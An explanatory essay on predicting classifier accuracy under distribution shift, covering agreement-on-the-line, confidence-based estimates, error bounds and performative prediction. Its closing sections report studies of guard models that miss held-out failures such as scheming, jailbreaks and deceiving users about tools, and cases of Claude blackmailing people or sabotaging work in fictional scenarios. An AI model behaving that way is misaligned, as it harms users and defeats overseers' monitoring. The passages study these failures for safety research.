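The agreement of two networks is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so it can be measured without labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks. They found that whenever OOD accuracy was close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy on the probit scale, OOD agreement was also close to a linear function of in-distribution agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

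| New data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| Later satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
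| Camelyon17 | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

Among the four close fits in the table, only CIFAR-10.2 had a statistically significant difference between the two slopes.

Accuracy on the line does not by itself imply this match, which also requires the networks' mistakes to differ enough for agreement to fall along with accuracy. Networks share many mistakes, and if two of them made exactly the same mistakes on the new data, their agreement would stay at 100% however far their accuracy fell.

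The simplest estimation procedure, ALine-S, has five steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the method's assumption probably fails.
5. Use the line to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

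For example, three networks have ID accuracies of 90%, 93% and 95%. The three pairs of networks agree on 88%, 90% and 92% of the ID data, and on 77.6%, 80.3% and 83.3% of the OOD data. On the probit scale, the line through these agreement rates has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. Applying this line to the ID accuracies gives estimated OOD accuracies of 80.3%, 84.8% and 88.1%.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For networks A and B, it sets:

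average of Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · (average of Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement))

Both averages are over A and B, and a is the fitted slope. Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's OOD accuracy. A network that agrees with the others less than the line predicts gets a lower estimate. The networks can be checkpoints from a single training run. Estimates from such checkpoints had average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

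Baek and colleagues found that the accuracy and agreement lines had matching slopes and intercepts only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest neighbours and linear classifiers had the same accuracy line as neural networks on CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, but different agreement lines. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) finds that, in a theoretical model, the slopes match but the intercepts can differ, which would bias the estimates.

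### Variety among fine-tuned models

This method is harder to apply to foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) because developers often fine-tune them only lightly, so several versions of one model may make nearly the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the versions differ: starting the final layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training on different random subsets. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% at a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points.

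| What varied | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Relations between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When the models had the same starting weights, they agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, so the method underestimated the loss of accuracy. The study offers no theory for why starting weights matter so much. If training preserves the starting weights only in directions where the training data do not vary, as in the linear model of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, models that start differently would disagree mainly on inputs unlike the training data.

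Fine-tuned language models built on different foundation models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, also showed agreement on the line. The method did not work reliably for models used without fine-tuning. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features did show matching lines, so the match may depend more on the features than on whether the classifier is a neural network.

### Estimates from a model's confidence

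A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of OOD accuracy is the average confidence on the new data. This assumes that the network is calibrated there, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but networks calibrated on old data often become overconfident on new data. A second method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the ID accuracy. It assumes that confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount.

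Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a network has 90% ID accuracy, ATC finds the threshold that 90% of the ID examples exceed. If 78% of the new examples exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method doesn't require the network's individual confidence values to be correct, but it assumes that the share of examples above the threshold still equals the accuracy on the new data.

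Plain agreement estimates the accuracy of two networks by how often they predict the same label. The original theory behind it requires calibration, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration may not be necessary in practice. Agreement ranked models by accuracy better on the cell images from WILDS than on ImageNet-R, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926, even though calibration was much worse on the cell images.

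Baek and colleagues compared these methods with their own. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| New data | ALine-D | ATC | Difference of confidences | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 66.2 | 6.7 |
| Later satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
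| Cell images | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| New wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 6.8 |

ATC is nearly as good as ALine-D on most shifts with a clear linear relation, and it needs only one network, but it was less accurate for weak networks. The advantage of ALine-D is the check in step 4, which indicates when its estimates may be unreliable. It did so on the wildlife cameras and Camelyon17, the natural shifts where ALine-D's errors were largest.

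ATC's estimates are also less accurate for new varieties of a known class. On Living-17, a dataset of broad animal classes, its average error rose from 4.2 points when the test images showed the same kinds of animal as the training images to 11.4 points when they showed new kinds. In a simple two-feature model, Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data.

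### A bound based on disagreement

An estimate that is right on average can still be dangerously optimistic for a particular hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the tested network on the old data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is:

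Δ = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data

If the critic's answers were the true labels, Δ would be exactly the increase in the network's error. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the real increase is no larger than the one the critic implies. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives:

OOD error ≤ ID error + Δ + √((n + 4m)·ln(1/δ)/(2nm))

Here n and m are the numbers of old and new examples. Suppose a network has an ID error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old data and 25% of the new. With 10,000 examples of each and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5 + (25 − 3) + 3.4, or about 30%.

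The critic is restricted to a linear classifier on the network's features or output scores, because an unrestricted critic could agree with the network on every old example and disagree on every new one, which would make the limit useless. The method therefore assumes that the true labels do not disagree with the network on new data much more often than the worst linear classifier that fits the old data does.

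Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. The table covers networks trained without methods for making the domains look alike.

| Method | True error within the predicted error | Average distance from the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 points |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.5 points |
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 points |
| Bound, critic on output scores | 99% | 15.0 points |
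| Bound, critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 points |

ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would do so about half the time. The confidence methods also overestimated accuracy more when the true accuracy was low, which is when a warning matters most. The bound is much safer but can be so cautious that a developer rejects a usable network.

The bound is less reliable for networks trained with methods such as DANN, which make features look alike across domains. This training also removes differences that the critic could use to disagree with the network, whether or not the network is right. For these networks, the critic that used output scores gave a valid bound only 75% of the time. The assumption behind the bound is almost equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so a developer cannot confirm it for a new shift without labels.

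### Help from an outside model

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model as a partial substitute for labels. The method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the tested network. It then blends the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores how well the tested network matches the blend. As in ATC, a threshold set on old data converts these scores into an error estimate.

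Across 18 sets of tests, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the best earlier method, and was the most accurate method on six sets. On natural shifts from CIFAR-10, its error was 2.1 points, against 7.0 for the best earlier method. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, while average confidence had an error of only 2.0. Replacing the foundation model with random predictions raised FRAP's average error only to 8.1 points, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the tested network and the threshold.

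A few labels would often give a better estimate. With 100 randomly chosen, correctly labelled examples from the new distribution, the average error of an accuracy estimate is at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that output a set of possible labels. When the shift is unrestricted, labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs do not provide enough information, but a labelled sample of the new data does.

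### Signs inside the network

Other methods try to predict OOD performance before any new data arrive. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a circuit for each class, meaning the small set of neurons and connections that produces the network's answer for that class. Their circuit alignment score is:

average similarity of same-class circuits across domains − average similarity of different-class circuits

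A high score means that the network recognizes dogs in much the same way in photos and paintings, but recognizes horses in a different way. Among 48 networks trained on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the held-out style, compared with 0.73 for ID accuracy and 0.72 for ALine-D. It also had the highest correlation on Office-Home and DomainNet.

The method requires several training domains, and Banerjee and colleagues assume without proof that a higher score goes with higher OOD accuracy. Their set of networks is also unusual because those trained with IRM were among the most accurate and those trained with ERM among the least, whereas ERM matched or beat IRM in the larger DomainBed comparison.

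*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues) uses the shape of a network's features to predict how well it will transfer to other datasets. The study compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 architectures, where the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. It tried to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets, such as flowers and cars, after training a new final layer. Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, while choosing the set whose features for each class varied in more directions was right 73% of the time. The new datasets have different classes and the final layer learns from their labels, so this tests transfer to new tasks, not accuracy on the same task after a shift.

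### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A network could also avoid some mistakes by flagging inputs that belong to none of its classes, which is usually called OOD detection. Researchers have often assumed that detection improves with ID accuracy. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. They applied 21 detectors to eight sets of unfamiliar images and measured how often a detector ranks a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one.

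Detection improved with ID accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), and declined slightly above it (−0.08). The improvement comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, which have low ID accuracy. The decline is too weak to predict much about an individual network, but the results give no reason to expect that raising accuracy further above 76% will improve detection.

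The pattern also depends on the detector. Detection fell clearly with ReAct, which limits unusually strong internal signals, but hardly at all with GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training methods that blend images or otherwise discourage overfitting. These methods raise ID accuracy but compress the features, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This fits Chou and colleagues' finding that the newer, more accurate weights usually had features that varied in fewer directions and transferred less well.

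## What the results mean for guarantees under natural shift

Hoeffding's inequality extends a test result to new data only if they come from the same distribution as the test data. To rely on the result at another hospital or in a later year, a developer needs an assumption about how the data have changed. Learning theory usually starts from the distance between the two distributions. The trends relating ID and OOD accuracy suggest a different assumption, that accuracy will fall by a predictable amount. That assumption would be far more useful, but it is hard to justify before anyone has labelled the new data.

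### Bounds based on distance

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance between the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. A correct answer is such an event, and its probability is the classifier's accuracy, so:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The bound holds for every classifier, but the distance is often close to its maximum of 1. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, and a new scanner shifts the mean of each by a twentieth of its standard deviation. Together, these shifts make old and new inputs almost perfectly distinguishable, so the distance is about 0.99 and the bound allows accuracy to change by up to 99 points. But if the classifier's answer and the correct label both depend on only one of the numbers, accuracy can change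 by at most 2 points.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, object to this distance on two grounds. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and it covers every conceivable event, including many that have nothing to do with a classifier's mistakes. Their own bound, for yes-or-no classification, considers only a chosen class of classifiers, H. With unlimited data it is:

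OOD error ≤ ID error + d/2 + λ

The term d is twice the largest change, from ID to OOD data, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of ID and OOD error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and training on ID data can't be expected to produce a good classifier for OOD data.

A developer can estimate d without labels by training a classifier of a related kind to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier mislabels 30% of each, d is 2·(1 − 0.3 − 0.3), or 0.8. With an ID error of 5% and a λ of 4%, the OOD error is then at most 5 + 40 + 4, or 49%, where the 40 is half of d. That bound is little better than guessing.

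Deep networks make matters worse. As with Rosenfeld and Garg's unrestricted critic, two networks may agree on every old slide and disagree on every new one. In that case d/2 is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Estimating d from m unlabelled examples of each distribution also adds a term for sampling error:

4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a modest v of 1,000, with 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is about 2, or 200 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take over 250 million examples from each distribution.

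Estimating λ requires labels from the new distribution, which the developer usually lacks, so the bound is more useful for understanding why a method might fail than for guaranteeing performance. For example, CORAL lowers d by making features look alike across domains, but this can raise λ by removing information about the label.

### Why these bounds don't produce a line

On a plot of ID against OOD accuracy, the total variation bound is a band around the diagonal. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNetV2, so, ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance between those distributions is at least 0.113. Even if it were exactly 0.113, the bound would allow another network with 78.3% ID accuracy to score anywhere from 67.0% to 89.6% on the new images, but real networks stay much closer to the trend.

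A smaller distance between the distributions narrows the range of OOD accuracies that such bounds allow, but only around the ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that these bounds can therefore make OOD accuracy highly predictable only when it is about equal to ID accuracy. In their experiments, OOD accuracy was highly predictable but clearly lower than ID accuracy. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues has the same limitation, and it also sets no lower limit on OOD error.

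The bounds are loose because they hold for every classifier, including ones nobody would train. Suppose each input has one correct label, and the shift doesn't change it. Then some classifier is right only on the set of inputs that loses the most probability under the shift, and its accuracy falls by the full total variation distance between the two distributions. Predicting a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy requires information about which classifiers people train.

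Miller and colleagues therefore define a correlation property for a pair of distributions and a particular family of models. It holds if there is one fixed increasing function g such that, for every model in the family:

|g(ID accuracy) − OOD accuracy| ≤ α

The function g can be any rising curve, including a probit line well below the diagonal. If the property holds with an α of one point, ID accuracy gives a tight guarantee for the new data. However, it is hard to show that the property holds for a particular model and shift.

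### The argument from the trends

An argument for relying on a trend has five premises:

1. The model has a certain property on the old distribution, such as 99% accuracy.
2. The new distribution belongs to a family of shifts for which a trend holds.
3. The model resembles those that set the trend.
4. The property is an average over the new data, not a worst case.
5. The shift does not respond to the model.

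If all five are true, the trend gives a good estimate of how the model will do on the new data. The first is usually the easiest to establish, because a large held-out test is enough. But ID scores on the wildlife photos were misleading when the test set contained near-copies of the training photos. When the property comes from a theorem, the theorem's assumptions must also hold.

### Whether the new data follow a trend

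Networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed a trend on each of four other photo collections. Miller and colleagues conclude that a developer who sees a trend for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts. That conclusion supports using satellite results from one period to plan for the next.

But similarity is hard to judge in advance. The satellite data had a close trend and the tumour data had none, even though moving a tumour detector to another hospital doesn't seem more drastic than moving a satellite classifier to later years and a different mix of regions.

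Knowing that a trend exists is also not enough, because the prediction depends on its slope and intercept. According to the lines that Baek and colleagues fitted, a network with 95% ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 gets about 87.7% on CIFAR-10.1 and 83.6% on CIFAR-10.2. Someone who used the CIFAR-10.1 line to predict performance on CIFAR-10.2 would expect an error rate of about 12% instead of 16%.

Fitting the line that relates in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy normally requires labels for some of the new data, and label-free estimates depend on other assumptions. With those labels, the developer can measure the model's accuracy directly. The trend is still useful for predicting how later models will do on the same data.

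### Whether the model resembles earlier ones

On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and modern networks fell on the same line, so a new architecture trained on the same images will probably fall on it too. The evidence is weaker for a model with a different training history.

Miller and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. Their results fell on a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. This suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from fitting the old images, and part from the new images being harder for current methods. On the wildlife photos, even weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, affected the relation for pretrained networks.

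Those CIFAR-10 networks did better than the usual line predicts, but a model can also do worse. Heavy tuning against one test set could put a model below the line, although this happened surprisingly little on ImageNet.

### Whether an average is enough

A trend in average accuracy can hide a group of cases for which better models do worse, as in the chest X-rays that Salaudeen and colleagues selected. A developer who needs a minimum accuracy for every group would need a trend in the worst group's accuracy.

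Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, looked for one in text classifiers. One task was to detect mentions of drug abuse in medical notes from two sources. They made positive notes about four times as common in one source as in the other for training, then varied the ratio from 10:1 to 1:10 for testing. They kept the overall share of positive notes and the share of notes from each source the same.

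Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the original mix did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on a mix with the ratio reversed. But worst-group accuracy was nearly linear in the logarithm of the ratio, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets. Five runs of one method cover a narrow range of models, so the lack of a trend between the two accuracies here is only weak evidence that none exists.

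Some of the observed regularity probably follows from arithmetic. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the negative notes from one hospital and 70% of the positive ones. Its accuracy there is 90% when a fifth of the notes are positive, 82.5% when half are, and 75% when four fifths are. Accuracy falls linearly as the share of positive notes rises because the accuracy on each class stays fixed. If doctors also started writing their notes differently, the 95% and 70% might change too, and then the linear relationship would no longer hold.

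Tan and colleagues recommend measuring this decline before deployment and then monitoring the ratio in incoming data. A developer can measure the decline by resampling existing labelled data, which is much cheaper than collecting data from a new site. Monitoring the ratio requires estimating how common positive cases are in each source, which usually means collecting some new labels. Tan and colleagues tested only two sources, two labels and one direction of shift.

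### Shifts that respond to the model

Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a common way this assumption can fail, in which acting on predictions changes the outcomes. For example, if a bank charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default.

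*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the new data with a distribution map D(θ), where θ is the deployed model's weights. Each model therefore has its own new distribution, so there is no common OOD test set for comparing models and fitting a line. The map can change the inputs, the outcomes for given inputs, or both. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), this framework includes strategic classification, where people alter their inputs to get a better result, such as loan applicants who learn what raises their score.

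Developers often respond by retraining on the latest data:

θ(next) = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Suppose 10% of borrowers default when the bank uses no model, and each point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. The first model predicts 10%, which is correct for the old data, but 15% of borrowers default once the bank uses it. Repeated retraining raises the prediction to 15%, then 17.5%, and eventually 20%, where it stays. The final model is accurate, but the default rate is twice what it was without a model.

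If each predicted point added more than one actual point, the predictions would keep rising until they reached an outside limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that standard convergence proofs require the data to respond only weakly to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. It also cites work showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize such feedback loops.

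Adversarial attacks depend more directly on the model, and Miller and colleagues note that accuracy under them does not follow the usual linear trend with ID accuracy. Regardless of ID accuracy, ordinary networks have almost no resistance to adversarial examples, while networks trained to resist them have some. We therefore cannot use a trend from natural shifts to predict how well a spam filter will work once spammers can test messages against it.

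### Rare failures

A trend that looks mild when measured by accuracy can multiply rare failures. The table uses an illustrative probit line with a slope of 0.7 and no intercept. For comparison, the last column uses the line Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 (slope 0.95, intercept −0.31).

| ID error | OOD error, slope 0.7 | Growth | OOD error, ImageNetV2 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.9 times | 18.2% |
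| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times | 0.4% |

A model with 99.9% ID accuracy, for example, is at 3.09 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 2.16, which corresponds to 98.5% OOD accuracy. The loss is only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points for a model with 90% ID accuracy, but failures become 15 times as common.

The two lines' predictions are almost the same at 10% ID error but differ by a factor of more than three at 0.1%. Data from ordinary models would not clearly show which line is right, and researchers have rarely measured trends at such low error rates. Wrong labels also make these measurements difficult, because if 0.5% of the test labels are wrong, they will outnumber the real failures of a model with a true error of 0.1%.

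Even measuring the ID failure rate takes many examples. Ten failures in 10,000 trials give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With a slope of 0.7, the predicted OOD rate ranges from 1.0% to 2.1%, even if the line is exactly right. To keep OOD failures to 0.1% under the same line, the model would need an ID failure rate of about 5 in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 trials with no failures.

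Distance bounds don't help much here, because they add a fixed amount to the error. If the ID failure rate is 0.1% and the total variation distance is only 0.01, the OOD rate could still be 1.1%. A limit on how much more common any kind of input can become would be better. If that limit is a factor of three, the failure rate can at most triple. But a new scanner may produce images that never occurred in the old data, and then no finite limit holds.

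### Planning for a loss of accuracy

The optimistic reading of the trends is that models usually degrade predictably, so developers can plan for it. For example, an agency that updates its satellite maps every few years could use the trend to choose between models and budget for corrections. The CIFAR-10 and satellite trends held across many kinds of model, and no distance bound predicts a deep network's performance as precisely.

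On a sceptical reading, a line fitted after the fact guarantees nothing about the next shift. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand whether a new hospital will resemble the satellite data or Camelyon17. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers who criticised misspecified benchmarks do not trust benchmarks with accuracy on the line for safety-critical uses such as medical diagnosis. They also warn that averaging results across datasets can hide important differences.

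The optimistic reading is well supported for average accuracy when the new data come from much the same process as before and people can check a sample. It's a poor basis for deployment when one kind of failure is very harmful, because a model can reach the predicted average accuracy and still fail on the cases where failure does the most harm.

### Reward models

Arguments about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, often have the same structure. A theorem or test shows that a system behaves well on inputs like those it was trained on, and developers hope it will behave well on other inputs too.

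One such system is a reward model, a network that scores answers and usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use the scores to train another model, called the policy. The usual test measures how often the reward model gives the better answer a higher score in a fixed set of pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during the policy's training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers. If these differ substantially from the test answers, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

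The shift also depends on the reward model, because the policy changes in response to it. Even without further training, a developer may generate 64 answers and use the one with the highest score. Suppose 0.1% of answers are bad but score high enough to be chosen. If these occur independently, about 6% of batches of 64 contain at least one. If the rate rises to 1.5%, as in the illustrative calculation, more than 60% of batches do.

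*RewardBench 2* (2025) found evidence of this problem in practice. Some reward models that started from a different base model than the policy, or were trained on out-of-distribution prompts, did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several answers but lagged behind when used to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

Several studies have measured accuracy on paired sets of old and new data. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for questions about images, one on each of three datasets, and tested each model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on data from the same source as the training data and 68.1% on data from the other two. The model trained on POVID got 100% on its own test set but 47.8% on another, slightly worse than guessing.

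The models had learned to rely on the text. Removing the images at test time lowered ID accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. The ID test could not have revealed the problem, because relying on the text worked well there. A revised training method, which gave more weight to examples where a text-only model fails, raised average OOD accuracy to 78.5%.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) created a synthetic shift in *reWordBench* by making small changes to the questions and answers in an existing benchmark, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or changing the format of the final answer. Model rankings were much less stable than on the repeated ImageNet test. The best of seven reward models of one type lost first place under 18 of the 28 kinds of change.

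They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model's accuracy with an ordinary reward model's.

| Kind of question | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
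| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On three of the four kinds of question, the model with lower accuracy on the original text was better on the altered text. A developer who chose by the original benchmark would have picked the less robust model. The comparison involves a method designed to improve robustness, so it doesn't show the trend among ordinary reward models.

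Accuracy does not always drop on OOD data. The video reward model in *SoliReward* (2025) was 78.48% accurate on ID data and 80.08% accurate on OOD data when judging whether movements and bodies looked realistic. The paper still treats ID accuracy as an insufficient guide to how useful a reward model will be.

### Monitors and safety training

A guard model is a classifier that reads an AI system's conversations and flags unsafe ones. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is difficult to find new ones to test them on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard model on a restricted dataset and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. They set the threshold so that the guard model flagged only 1% of safe in-distribution conversations.

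| Unsafe conversations | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Deceiving users about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% |

The guard averages 31.3% on the seven new kinds of failure. The published average of 38.8% is higher because it includes the ID test, where the guard scored 90.8%. That score was accurate for familiar failures, but a developer could not have used it to predict whether the guard would catch 83% of a new kind or none.

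Adding detectors for unfamiliar inputs raised the average over the new kinds of failure to 39.2%, but the combined system also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. In a version with only one of the two detectors, adding 20 Swahili examples to its data cut these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. Training on more kinds of failure helped with some of the remaining kinds, but for most it made little difference beyond what similarity between the kinds would explain.

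In the study's main comparison of nine monitoring methods, those with low ID scores also had low OOD scores. However, six of the nine flagged about 91% of ID failures but averaged between 29% and 39% on new kinds of failure. Encouragingly, larger guard models caught more unseen failures, but this does not establish a linear relation between ID and OOD scores.

The evidence on trained policies is similar. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's language model Claude sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work to reach a goal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios cut the average rate of such behaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

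This training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advises users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced about the same rate of misbehaviour on the original scenarios and better results on a broader assessment. The original scenarios were close to the first model's training data but far from the advice data, so a low rate of misbehaviour on them was stronger evidence of good general behaviour for the model trained on advice.

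The original fault had a similar cause. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for chat but not for tasks where the model acts through tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even when the tools were no help with the request.

Earlier training can also affect how a model generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values in new situations. Two policies with the same final safety training may therefore not be similar in the way the argument from the trends requires.

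*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four further kinds of failure in leading models acting on their own in new scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These case studies show that such failures can occur, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

No study has established a trend for reward models or safety behaviour comparable to the one for image classifiers. Establishing one would require many models with the same training data, matched ID and OOD tests, and enough trials to measure low failure rates. Until then, a proof or test showing that a policy fails on 0.1% of training-like inputs gives no reliable estimate of its failure rate on other inputs. The 1.5% from the illustrative line should not be used as an estimate either.
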